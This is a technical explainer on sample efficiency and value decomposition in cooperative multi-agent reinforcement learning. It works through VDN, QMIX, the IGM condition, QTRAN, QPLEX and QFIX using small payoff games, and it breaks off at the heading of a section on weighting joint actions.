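# Sample efficiency of centralized training with decentralized execution in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

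## What is centralized training with decentralized execution, and what counts as a sample?

Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) is a way to train a team of artificial agents. The agents learn together, with shared information, and afterwards each one acts on its own observations alone. CTDE is used in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. *MATCHA* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for such problems, but notes that most successes in the field rely on methods that need millions or tens of millions of steps of interaction with the environment. That number may be tolerable in a fast simulator but too high for physical robots or a slow simulator. Researchers therefore care about sample efficiency, which is how few steps of experience a method needs to reach a stated level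 of performance.

### Two robots on a grid

In a simple example, two robots move on a five-by-five grid. Each must fetch a parcel and bring it to an exit. At every time step, each robot picks one of five actions: move in one of four directions, or stay put. The team earns a point for each parcel delivered and loses a point when the robots collide. Both robots receive the same reward, whichever of them caused it.

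The state is the complete description of the situation, which here means the positions of both robots and both parcels. A robot seldom knows all of it. Suppose each robot's observation covers only the three-by-three block of cells around it. The two robots' actions at one step form the joint action, and there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible joint actions. A policy is a rule for choosing a robot's action in any situation. The current observation may leave out something that matters, such as a parcel the robot passed three steps ago, so a good policy usually uses the robot's history, the sequence of its past observations and actions.

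The standard formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it with a set of agents, a set of states with a probability of starting in each, and a set of actions for each agent. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action. The whole team shares one reward function, and an observation function gives the probability of each joint observation. The model also has either a horizon (the number of steps until the task ends) or a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A solution gives each agent a policy that depends only on that agent's own history.

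That last condition makes the problem very hard to solve exactly. Suppose each robot had two possible observations and the task lasted three steps. A robot could then face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, and with five actions available in each, it would have 5⁷ = 78,125 deterministic policies. The pair would have more than six billion joint policies. A problem with a single agent that observes the full state can be solved optimally in time polynomial in the problem's size, but Amato notes that a finite Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case.

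Learning methods do not search through such a list. Many of them estimate a Q-function instead. Q(s, a) is the discounted future reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Q-learning starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′, and makes this temporal-difference update:

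Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on what just happened, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to close. For example, a robot with a parcel is two moves from the exit. Its estimate for the right move is 0, the move earns no reward, and the best action in the next cell already has an estimated value of 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the update raises the estimate to 0.45, which carries information about the reward back by one cell.

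When the robot cannot observe the state, its history replaces s, and when there are too many histories for a table, a neural network computes the estimates. Nearly every method of this kind also uses epsilon-greedy exploration and a replay buffer. In epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. A replay buffer stores past steps so that the algorithm can reuse them, often many times. Methods that learn from such old data are called off-policy, while on-policy methods learn only from data the current policy has just gathered.

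### Three ways to train the pair

A fully centralized learner treats the team as a single agent. It takes in both robots' histories and picks one of the 25 joint actions, so any single-agent method can be used. This approach scales poorly, since ten such robots have almost ten million joint actions. The robots must also keep communicating after training, because what one should do may depend on what the other observes.

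Independent learners are the other extreme. Each robot runs its own Q-learning on its own observations and treats its teammate as part of the environment, so it has five actions to evaluate, however large the team. But the teammate is also learning, so the environment keeps changing from the robot's perspective. Amato notes that independent Q-learning may fail to converge for this reason.

A CTDE method falls in between. During training, the algorithm may use both histories, the joint action and even the true state, which neither robot can observe. Each robot's policy takes only that robot's history as input, so the components that use the shared information can be discarded after training.

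| | Available to the algorithm in training | Available to each agent in execution |
|---|---|---|
| Fully centralized learner | All histories and actions, team reward | All agents' histories |
| Independent learner | One agent's history and actions, team reward | Its own history |
| CTDE method | All histories and actions, team reward, often the true state | Its own history |

Independent learners normally learn at the same time in the same environment, so their training is a form of joint training. In separate training, each robot practises its own sub-task on a grid without the other robot, and the two meet only at execution. Both are sometimes called "decentralized", but only joint training exposes a robot to its teammate while it learns.

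CTDE is also loosely defined. Amato observes that it has no formal definition, and counts any method that learns with information or coordination that will be unavailable during execution. By that definition, independent learners that share one neural network qualify. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, instead classify these learners as independent, whether or not they share a network. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "centralized training" to mean only that agents share a Q-network, with no value function for the team as a whole. *ACPO* (2026) defines CTDE more narrowly than Amato does, including only methods whose policies are also decentralized during training. This excludes methods that train a joint policy and later distill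 it into separate ones. A result about "centralized training" may therefore not apply to QMIX.

Even under a strict definition, CTDE is a design principle and "not one algorithm", as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. In value decomposition, one of its two main families, each agent has its own utility function, and training combines these into a joint value function for the team. VDN (value decomposition networks) adds the utilities, while QMIX combines them with a learned function whose output never decreases when one of them increases. Each agent then picks the action with the highest utility under its own function.

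The other family uses centralized critics. Each agent has an actor, which is an explicit policy, and training relies on a critic, which estimates value from all agents' information and is not needed during execution. MADDPG applies the idea to continuous actions such as steering. COMA estimates an agent's contribution by comparing the value of the joint action with the average value over the other actions that agent might have taken, while its teammates' actions stay fixed. MAPPO adds a critic with global information to PPO, a widely used on-policy method. How much the central information helps is not obvious. According to Amato, actor-critic methods with centralized and with independent critics are theoretically the same under mild assumptions and often perform about equally well. The dispute over sample efficiency discussed here mainly concerns value decomposition.

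### Four ways to count

Here, a sample is one environment step, in which every agent acts once, though other conventions exist. RLlib, the Ray project's reinforcement learning library, lets users count either "env_steps", one for each step of the environment however many agents act, or "agent_steps", one for each agent's action. The second count is twice the first for the two robots and 27 times the first for a team of 27.

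The choice matters most when comparing joint with separate training. Suppose the two robots train together for a million environment steps, while another pair trains separately for 500,000 steps each. Both pairs use a million environment steps, but the joint pair uses two million agent steps and the separate pair uses one million. If the two separate runs take place side by side, they finish in the time it takes to run 500,000 steps. Reporting only the length of each run would therefore make separate training appear to need half as many environment steps as it did, even though no robot learned faster.

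A third count is the number of gradient updates, the corrections to the neural network's weights. Classic deep Q-learning makes one update per environment step, as Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, but this ratio can be changed. More updates per step extract more from the same data, up to a point, but require more computation. Ye and colleagues designed their system so that extra processors would not lower the ratio, because they regard it as important for sample efficiency. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) varied how many times MAPPO went over each batch of data in SMAC, a set of StarCraft battle tasks. Five or ten passes worked well, but fifteen consistently led to a worse policy. They suspect that heavy reuse changes all the agents' policies too much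 at once, so each agent has to learn alongside teammates whose behavior keeps shifting.

Training can also be measured in wall-clock time, which depends heavily on software and hardware. With *JaxMARL* (2023), a library that runs environments and learning together on accelerator chips, 1,024 complete QMIX training runs on simple particle tasks took 198.4 seconds. A single run with PyMARL, an older library, took an hour and ten minutes. This speedup does not mean that QMIX became more sample-efficient.

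An algorithm that needs fewer samples can take longer to train. On single-agent control tasks, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that PPO, with 2,048 environments in parallel, often reached strong performance sooner than two algorithms that needed fewer samples. Model-based multi-agent methods save real steps by learning a model of the environment and planning or practising inside it, but Ye and colleagues report that they can be several orders of magnitude slower than model-free methods. Some methods gain speed without needing more samples. Ye and colleagues' system processed 16.3 times as many steps per second as MAZero, an earlier model-based method, and matched or beat its sample efficiency. Gallici and colleagues removed the replay buffer and ran many environments in parallel, which made their form of Q-learning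 up to 50 times faster than the traditional kind with no loss of sample efficiency.

Benchmark studies differ in how many environment steps each method gets. Papoudakis and colleagues gave on-policy methods ten times as many steps as off-policy methods (40 million against four million on SMAC). They considered this fair because on-policy methods do not reuse data but are not generally slower when the simulator is reasonably fast. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with QMIX at equal numbers of environment steps. Either choice is defensible, but the final scores from the first comparison do not rank the methods by sample efficiency.

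### Slow learning and poor policies

People call a method inefficient when it learns a good policy slowly or when it settles permanently on a poor one. More samples fix only the first problem. Yu and colleagues saw both problems when they varied the amount of data MAPPO collected before each update. They measured sample efficiency as the number of environment steps needed to reach a strong win rate (80% or 90% on SMAC), and recorded "NaN" for runs that never reached it. With too little data per update, the final policy was poor. Beyond a certain amount, more data could slow learning without improving the final policy.

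A small game shows the second failing in pure form. In the climbing game, two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the payoff in the corresponding cell:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **A2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A3** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best joint action, A3 with B1, has a payoff of 11, or 275 over the 25 rounds that Papoudakis and colleagues used. MAPPO and three other on-policy methods scored exactly 175 in every run, which is 7 a round. Once the agents have settled on A2 and B2, the payoff drops to −30 if either agent alone switches to its part of the best joint action, so both learn to stay where they are. These methods had 2.5 million steps to explore nine joint actions, so a lack of samples is not a plausible explanation for their failure to settle on the best one.

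The two failings are harder to tell apart on larger tasks, because either could produce a learning curve that is flat when the budget runs out. Which method counts as more sample-efficient also depends on the target performance level. On a set of particle tasks, Ye and colleagues found that MAMBA, another model-based method, improved faster than their own at first but converged to results that were worse or at best comparable. MAMBA is therefore the more sample-efficient of the two if the target is modest, but it may never reach a demanding target, in which case it would have no sample count to compare.

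Whether joint training wastes samples depends on the alternative and the task, so the general claim by some researchers that CTDE is wasteful cannot be checked as it stands. A CTDE method may well need fewer samples than a fully centralized learner, which faces millions of joint actions with ten robots. It may need more than training two robots separately, each on an empty grid, which may be enough if they rarely meet at work. But if the robots have to lift a crate together, practising alone may never teach them how.

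## How do VDN and QMIX split the team's value among the agents?

VDN and QMIX both compute the value of a joint action from the agents' utilities, so they don't need a separate estimate for each one. They combine the utilities with different formulas, and each formula limits which team values the method can represent.

### VDN adds the utilities

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced VDN. Their main assumption is that the joint value function is approximately a sum:

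Q_tot(h, a) = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N)

Here h_i is agent i's history and a_i its action, while h and a are the joint history and joint action. The assumption is most plausible when the team reward is a sum of parts that each depend mainly on what one agent sees and does. Two robots delivering parcels nearly meet this condition while they stay apart. The penalty for a collision does not fit, because it depends on both robots' moves at once.

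Training computes a single error from the team reward, with no information about how to divide that reward, and passes the error back through the sum of the agents' utilities. Suppose the utilities of the two chosen actions are 0.4 and 0.2, so Q_tot is 0.6, and the target is 1. The error of 0.4 pushes both utilities up equally, even if only the first robot delivered a parcel. Correcting the second robot's undeserved credit takes many samples. When the second robot takes the same action while the first delivers nothing, Q_tot is too high and the second robot's utility comes down. In effect, VDN runs a regression on the team's value with a separate set of coefficients for each agent.

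Training fits only the sum of the utilities, Q_tot, so a single utility doesn't predict anything on its own. Adding 5 to all of one robot's utilities and subtracting 5 from all of the other's would change neither Q_tot nor either robot's choices. Sunehag and colleagues therefore do not require a utility to be the value function of any particular reward.

The sum leaves far less to learn. In one situation, an additive function for ten robots with five actions each has 41 free parameters (four per robot and a constant), while an unrestricted table has 9,765,625. Each sample also changes the estimates for many joint actions. For example, a step in which the third robot moves left changes the estimated value of all 1,953,125 joint actions that include that move. This is the main reason to expect VDN to need fewer samples than a fully centralized learner, but it holds only to the extent that the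 sum is a good approximation.

Sunehag and colleagues' second reason for avoiding the fully centralized learner was what they call the "lazy agent" problem. After one agent learns something useful, the other learns to do little, because its exploration gets in the first agent's way and lowers the team reward.

### QMIX mixes them monotonically

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a learned function f of the utilities, which also depends on the state s:

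Q_tot(h, a, s) = f( Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, Q_N(h_N, a_N); s ), with ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX requires Q_tot to be monotonic in each agent's utility, meaning that Q_tot cannot fall if one agent's utility rises while the others stay fixed. VDN's sum meets this condition because its slope with respect to each utility is 1, so QMIX can represent everything that VDN can.

QMIX has three kinds of network. Each agent has a recurrent agent network, which takes the current observation and the agent's last action as input, keeps a memory of earlier steps, and outputs one utility per action. If the agents share the weights of this network, each agent's input includes its identity so that agents can still behave differently.

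The mixing network takes the utilities of the chosen actions and outputs Q_tot. Its weights are never negative and its activation function is increasing, so the network is monotonic. Its biases can have either sign, because a bias shifts the output without reversing any slope.

The third kind is the hypernetwork, a network whose outputs serve as the weights of another network. QMIX's hypernetworks take the state as input and produce the mixing network's weights and biases, with an absolute value applied to the weights to keep them non-negative. With this design, Q_tot can rise or fall as a state feature increases. Feeding the state directly into the mixing network would be simpler, but the non-negative weights would then prevent Q_tot from falling when any feature increased, even one such as the distance to the exit, where a larger value should be able to lower Q_tot.

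In the longer journal version, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a training step that runs roughly as follows:

1. The agents play an episode with epsilon-greedy exploration. The episode goes into the replay buffer along with the true states.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored episodes. For every time step in them, the agent networks compute the utilities of the actions the agents took, the hypernetworks turn the state into mixing weights, and the mixing network outputs Q_tot.
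3. A target network, which is an older copy of all these networks, evaluates the next time step. Each agent's copy finds its highest utility, and the copy of the mixing network combines these into the highest next Q_tot. The target is y = r + γ max Q_tot(next step).
4. The loss is the sum of (y − Q_tot)² over the batch.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the agent networks and the hypernetworks together. From time to time, the algorithm copies the new weights into the target network.

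For the weights θ_i of agent i's network, the chain rule gives the gradient for one sample:

∂L/∂θ_i = −2 (y − Q_tot) · ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i · ∂Q_i/∂θ_i

The first factor, the error, is the same for the whole team, while the second, the slope, is specific to the agent and depends on the state. For example, in a mixing network with one hidden unit, the hypernetworks might output 0.5 and −2 for the two robots' input weights in some state, which become 0.5 and 2 after the absolute value. The hidden bias is −0.3, the output weight 1.5 and the output bias 0.2. With utilities of 1 and 0.4, the hidden unit receives 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1 and passes it on unchanged, so Q_tot is 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. If the target is 1.9, the error is 0.2. The slope is 0.75 for the first robot and 3 for the second, so the second robot's utility gets a gradient four times as large, whereas in VDN both would get the same gradient.

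A single sample still cannot raise the utility of one agent's chosen action and lower another's, because no slope is negative.

QMIX's mixing network uses the activation function ELU instead of ReLU, a common choice that outputs zero for every negative input. Rashid and colleagues point out that because the network's weights are non-negative, a negative input is likely to stay negative. ReLU would then output zero, and none of the agents would receive a gradient. ELU flattens gradually below zero, so it still passes some gradient.

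After training, each agent keeps only its own utility function.

### Why separate choices give the best joint action

Acting separately works only if the agents' individual choices, put together, are also the best choice for the team. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition Individual-Global-Max (IGM):

argmax Q_tot(h, a) = ( argmax Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_N(h_N, a_N) )

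Monotonicity implies IGM by a short argument. Take any joint action, and let a_i* be the action with the highest utility for agent i. Switch the first agent to a_1*. Its utility rises or stays the same, the other utilities do not change, and so Q_tot cannot fall. Then switch the second agent, and so on:

f(Q_1(a_1), Q_2(a_2), …) ≤ f(Q_1(a_1*), Q_2(a_2), …) ≤ … ≤ f(Q_1(a_1*), …, Q_N(a_N*))

Since the starting point was arbitrary, no joint action beats the one made up of the individual best actions.

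Where a slope is zero, other joint actions can tie with the best one on Q_tot even though some agent's utility is lower. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write IGM with a subset sign. Every combination of individual best actions is a best joint action, but there may be other best joint actions that the agents would not find. This does no harm in execution because the agents need only one best joint action.

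With IGM, N agents can find the best joint action by each comparing their own |A| utilities, where |A| is the number of actions per agent, instead of comparing all |A|^N joint actions. For ten robots with five actions each, that means comparing 50 utilities instead of 9,765,625 joint values, and no robot needs to know what the others observe. Computing the target in step 3 the same way takes less computation for every training sample. Any reduction in environment steps comes instead from having fewer values to learn.

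IGM guarantees only that the agents' individual choices together maximize the learned Q_tot. If the learned Q_tot is highest for the wrong joint action, the agents will choose that action.

### The two-step game

Rashid and colleagues designed a small game in which this happens to VDN. In the first step, agent 1 chooses which of two payoff games the pair will play in the second step, and agent 2's action has no effect. The first game pays 7 whatever the agents do. The second has these payoffs:

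| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is for the agents to enter the second game and both play B. Rashid and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX for 5,000 episodes with random actions (ε = 1), so both methods saw every combination of actions, and any difference in their results could come only from their ability to represent the payoffs.

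VDN has to approximate the second game by a sum. When every cell is equally common in the data, the additive fit with the smallest squared error gives each cell its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. The row and column for B both average 4.5 and the whole table averages 2.5, so the best cell, where both agents play B, gets 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5. The cell where both play A gets −1.5 and the other two get 2.5, which leaves every cell off by 1.5.

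QMIX can represent the table exactly. For example, each agent can have utility 0 for A and 1 for B, and the mixing function can turn a total of 0, 1 or 2 into 0, 1 or 8. This function is not a straight line, but it is increasing. The values that the two methods actually learned are close to the calculation (γ was 0.99):

| | Correct value | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second game, both play A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
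| Second game, one plays A and one B | 1 | 2.31 to 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Second game, both play B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |
| First step, choose the game that pays 7 | 6.93 | 6.94 | 6.93 |
| First step, choose the second game | 7.92 | 6.35 | 7.92 |

Agents trained with VDN therefore earn 7, while agents trained with QMIX earn 8. VDN still ranks "both play B" highest within the second game, so its agents would earn the 8 if they entered it. They choose wrongly at the first step because the target for that step uses VDN's highest estimated value for the second step, which is too low.

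The 6.5 also depends on the agents acting at random. If each agent in the second game prefers B and acts randomly only with probability ε, the same least-squares calculation values the best cell at 8 − 1.5ε², which is above 7 for any ε below about 0.82. With mostly greedy data, VDN could represent the best cell's value, the one that matters here, quite accurately by fitting rarely visited cells less well. So although an additive function cannot fit every cell of this game, VDN would not necessarily choose the 7 under ordinary exploration.

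Rashid and colleagues also tested which part of QMIX was responsible. Removing the hidden layer leaves a weighted sum whose weights depend on the state, and the agents then earned 7. They also earned 7 when a state-dependent term was added to VDN. With a nonlinear mixing network whose weights did not depend on the state, they earned 8. The nonlinear mixing therefore made the difference in this game, though each agent could already observe the full state. Rashid and colleagues later tried random payoff tables for two to four agents and again found that QMIX estimated the highest value much more accurately than VDN.

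### From additive to IGM

Every additive function is monotonic in the utilities, and every monotonic function satisfies IGM, but neither statement holds in reverse. The table lists these assumptions from strongest to weakest.

| Assumption | When one agent switches action | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The change in team value is the same whatever the teammates do | VDN |
| Monotonic | The size of the change may depend on the teammates, but a gain cannot turn into a loss | QMIX |
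| IGM only | A gain may turn into a loss, provided that the agents' top actions still form the best joint action | QPLEX, QFIX and, approximately, QTRAN |

In the second game above, switching from A to B gains 1 if the teammate plays A and 7 if the teammate plays B. A monotonic function can represent this, but a sum cannot. If the 0 in the table is changed to a 2, as in another example from Rashid and colleagues, switching from A to B loses 1 if the teammate plays A and still gains 7 if the teammate plays B. No monotonic function can represent this, because each agent's utilities must rank A and B in one fixed order. The closest monotonic fit replaces the payoffs 2, 1 and 1 with their average and keeps the 8, so QMIX still finds the best joint action and its correct value. On harsher payoff tables, it may choose the wrong joint action.

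IGM, by contrast, holds for the changed table as long as both agents have a higher utility for B, regardless of how the rest is ordered.

### How QTRAN, QPLEX and QFIX reach further

Son and colleagues designed QTRAN to handle any task that satisfies IGM. It learns an unrestricted joint value function, which this account will call Q_joint, alongside the sum of the utilities. A third network adds a correction V that depends on the joint history but not on the actions. Training pushes these towards two conditions:

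- At the joint action made up of the agents' top choices, the sum of utilities plus V equals Q_joint.
- At every other joint action, the sum plus V is at least as large as Q_joint.

These conditions are enough for IGM. The sum is highest when every agent takes its top choice, and there it equals Q_joint. For every other joint action, Q_joint is at most the sum, so it cannot exceed its value at the agents' top choices.

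QTRAN has one loss for learning Q_joint from rewards and one for each condition. It always computes the loss for the first condition on the agents' current top choices, even when the stored sample contains a different joint action. Son and colleagues explain that checking the condition only on sampled actions would take too many samples, since the agents rarely take the optimal action in training.

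The losses only encourage the two conditions, so IGM holds only approximately. Rashid and colleagues note that enforcing the conditions exactly would mean solving an optimization problem over all joint actions, which takes too much computation. The second condition also lets a poor joint action have a sum of utilities almost as high as that of the best one, so small errors can change the agents' choices. Son and colleagues introduced a variant, QTRAN-alt, that forces the sum closer to Q_joint for some of the poor actions. In their hardest pursuit task, with four agents, the basic version never reached a positive reward, while QTRAN-alt kept improving.

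Violations of IGM may also worsen the training data. Agents explore mostly by following their individual top choices, so if those choices do not form the joint action with the highest joint value, the replay buffer fills with less useful experience. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, suggest this as a reason for QTRAN's poor results on StarCraft.

It is also unclear whether QTRAN can represent every function that satisfies IGM. Amato points out that its proofs show only that the method itself satisfies IGM.

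QPLEX builds IGM into the network itself. It works with advantages. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best available action, so it is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. In these terms, IGM requires the joint advantage to be zero exactly when every agent's own advantage is zero. QPLEX computes

Q_tot(h, a) = Σ V_i(h) + Σ λ_i(h, a) A_i(h, a_i), with every λ_i > 0

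where V_i is agent i's highest utility and A_i is the advantage of its action, both after a positive rescaling that depends on the joint history (V_i also receives a shift). The weights λ_i can depend on the whole joint action, which is where QPLEX gains its extra freedom.

For example, it can represent the changed table with the payoffs 2, 1, 1 and 8. The two V terms can add up to 8, with each agent having an advantage of 0 for B and −1 for A. When only one agent plays A, a weight of 7 reduces the value to 1. When both play A, a weight of 3 for each agent reduces it to 2. Because the weights are positive, no choice of weights could raise the value of a worse joint action above 8.

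Wang and colleagues proved that, with sufficiently flexible networks, QPLEX can represent every function that satisfies IGM. To do this, it uses a larger mixing component with attention, a mechanism that computes weights from the inputs. Larger attention modules converged faster on a payoff game, but Wang and colleagues report that complex networks are harder to train efficiently, so they used a small module for StarCraft.

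Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most of this machinery is unnecessary. They show that one positive weight for the whole team suffices. Their method, QFIX, takes a simpler decomposition such as VDN or QMIX and rescales its joint advantage:

Q_tot(h, a) = w(h, a) · A_simple(h, a) + b(h), with w > 0

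The best joint action has an advantage of zero, so its value is b. Every other joint action has a negative advantage, which w can scale to any negative number, so its value can be anything below b. In the changed table, with VDN as the simpler method, b is 8. When one agent plays A, the summed advantage is −1 and w is 7. When both agents play A, the sum is −2 and w is 3.

The version that Baisero and colleagues tested, Q+FIX, adds a correction to the simpler method's Q_tot instead of replacing it. It can represent the same functions but performs better in practice. They report the number of parameters in the mixing component on SMACv2, a newer set of StarCraft tasks (these figures are for teams of one of the game's three races, the Protoss):

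| Mixing component | 5 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 882,000 |
| Q+FIX on top of VDN | 20,000 | 138,000 |
| Q+FIX on top of QMIX | 54,000 | 743,000 |

Covering the full IGM class does not require a large network, since the version of Q+FIX built on VDN is smaller than QMIX, but keeping training stable takes more care. QPLEX trained unstably in two of the nine SMACv2 scenarios. Q+FIX was more stable, but it relies on a technique, also used in QPLEX, that stops gradients from flowing through the advantages in the correction term. Baisero and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why this helps. They also sometimes kept the correction small for about the first 5% of training.

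Two further problems limit the benefit of covering the full IGM class. First, common implementations of QPLEX compute the weights from the state alone instead of the joint history. According to Baisero and colleagues, that version still satisfies IGM but no longer covers the full class. Second, a method that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them. Tao and colleagues found that QPLEX can settle permanently on a poor joint action if the agents already favor it.

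### What acting separately requires

To act alone, each agent must be able to pick its part of the joint action from its own history. IGM also requires these picks to maximize the learned Q_tot. VDN's additivity and QMIX's monotonicity restrict the values of all the other joint actions too. Separate execution does not need these restrictions. VDN and QMIX impose them because they are an easy way to guarantee IGM, but they limit what the methods can represent.

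IGM on its own rules out very little when every agent sees the full state. If there is a single best joint action, one can always give each agent a high utility for its part of that action and a low utility for everything else. Ties can make the strict form of IGM impossible to satisfy. Suppose two robots must both go left or both go right, and the two options are equally good. Two of the four joint actions are then best, but equal utilities for left and right would make all four look best. If both robots' utilities favor left, they pick out only one of the two best joint actions, which is enough to act well and satisfies the subset form.

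Partial observability is the more serious obstacle. Suppose one robot can see whether the left corridor is blocked, but its teammate at the fork cannot. A fully centralized learner would send the teammate right when the corridor is blocked and left when it is clear. But the teammate's own history is the same in both cases, so it computes the same utilities and makes the same choice. The centralized values violate IGM here, and a more flexible mixing network would not help. The robots must communicate or settle for the best policy that each can follow alone.

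*High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) notes that if a method gives up IGM, its agents must search explicitly for the best joint action during execution, often with the help of an extra network. Actor-critic methods avoid this search, since each actor chooses its action without maximizing a joint value function.

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, tried to get IGM without building it in, by removing the sign constraint from QMIX's mixing network. Without the constraint, the agents' individually best actions may not maximize Q_tot during training, which makes the usual target unreliable. They instead used the value of the next joint action the agents actually took, as in the older algorithm SARSA. They argue that if agents explore almost greedily, training will still end in utilities that satisfy IGM, because all other perfect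 fits to the payoffs are unstable.

Their proof, which covers games with a single state, does not work as written. It treats some perfect fits as saddle points, from which the loss can fall further. But the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, so a perfect fit is already at the minimum of zero. The experiments are better evidence. In two payoff games with three actions per agent, the unconstrained network learned the correct payoffs, and its utilities led both agents to the best joint action, while QMIX's utilities did not.

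## What happens when the team's value does not split that way?

When a task's values do not fit a sum or a monotonic function, VDN and QMIX learn an approximation, which often still ranks the best joint action highest. But when a failed attempt at cooperation brings a large penalty, the agents can learn never to attempt it, and further training may not change that.

### A game that defeats the sum

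Son and colleagues used a small game to motivate QTRAN. Action 1 can be read as lifting one end of a crate, and actions 2 and 3 as two ways of leaving it on the ground. The team's reward is 8 if both agents lift, −12 if only one lifts and the crate drops, and 0 if neither lifts.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **A2** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **A3** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If every cell is equally common in the data, the additive fit follows from the table's averages, as in the two-step game. The row and column for action 1 each average −5.33, the other rows and columns average −4, and the whole table averages −4.44. The fit therefore assigns −6.22 to the best cell, −4.89 to the cells in which one agent lifts alone, and −3.56 to the four safe cells, so VDN's agents leave the crate alone and earn 0. A fully centralized learner with a separate estimate for each of the nine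 cells would find the 8 after trying each cell once.

The result depends on how often the agents try action 1. Suppose each agent plays it with probability p, independently of the other. An agent that lifts then earns 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 on average, and an agent that plays safe earns −12p. The additive fit ranks each agent's actions by these averages, so it favors lifting only if

20p − 12 > −12p, which means p > 3/8.

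Epsilon-greedy exploration cannot reach this threshold of 3/8 when agents favor a safe action. With three actions, an agent that favors action 2 or 3 plays action 1 with probability ε/3, which is at most 1/3. More samples make the estimates of the two averages more precise but don't change which is larger. Agents that already favor lifting play it with probability 1 − 2ε/3, which is above 3/8 for any ε below 15/16, so they keep lifting. Training usually starts with nearly random actions, though, and those lead agents toward the safe actions.

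Researchers call this effect relative overgeneralization. An agent prefers an action that does well on average across its teammates' actions to the one that belongs to the best joint action. Independent learners also show this effect. In this game they estimate the same two averages as VDN, 20p − 12 and −12p, so joint training gives VDN no advantage over them.

The same calculation gives a threshold of c/(R + 2c) when acting together earns a reward R and acting alone incurs a penalty c. The threshold rises towards 1/2 as the penalty grows, and each additional action makes random play less likely to reach it. If the crate game had only one safe action, random play would choose lifting half the time, and an ε above 3/4 would be enough to escape.

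Giving every agent all the information does not necessarily solve the problem. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the climbing game, where the best payoff of 11 lies next to penalties of −30. Two fully centralized learners that chose joint actions consistently found the payoff of 11. DCMAC, an actor-critic method that gives every agent all the information but chooses each agent's action separately, settled on a payoff of 7.

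### Where monotonic fitting fails

QMIX can also end up at a safe joint action. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an idealized QMIX that sees every joint action equally often and finds the monotonic function with the smallest squared error. For the crate game, the paper gives a fit with −12 in the best cell and the correct value in every other cell.

That fit has a total squared error of 20² = 400. A closer monotonic fit keeps the 8 and assigns −6 to every other cell, which gives an error of 288. The closest monotonic fit to uniform data would therefore lead the agents to lift the crate.

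QMIX can still miss this solution. If both agents already rank action 1 last, the best fit with that ranking puts −8 in the first row and column and 0 elsewhere, with an error of 320. Gradient descent can stop there, because no small change reduces the error. The best fit also depends on how often the agents try action 1. If each agent independently chooses it with probability p, the exact monotonic fit ranks it first only when p exceeds about 0.32. Uniform play, with p = 1/3, barely meets this condition, and agents that favor a safe action fail to meet it once their exploration rate ε drops below about 0.95.

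A slightly different table defeats even the exact fit to uniform data. Tao and colleagues replaced two of the zeros with a 3 and a 5:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **A2** | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| **A3** | −12 | 0 | 5 |

The closest monotonic fit now ranks action 1 last for both agents, with an error of 326. The best fit that still ranks the joint action with value 8 highest has an error of 410. QMIX's agents therefore choose the joint action with value 5, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

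### Weighting the important joint actions

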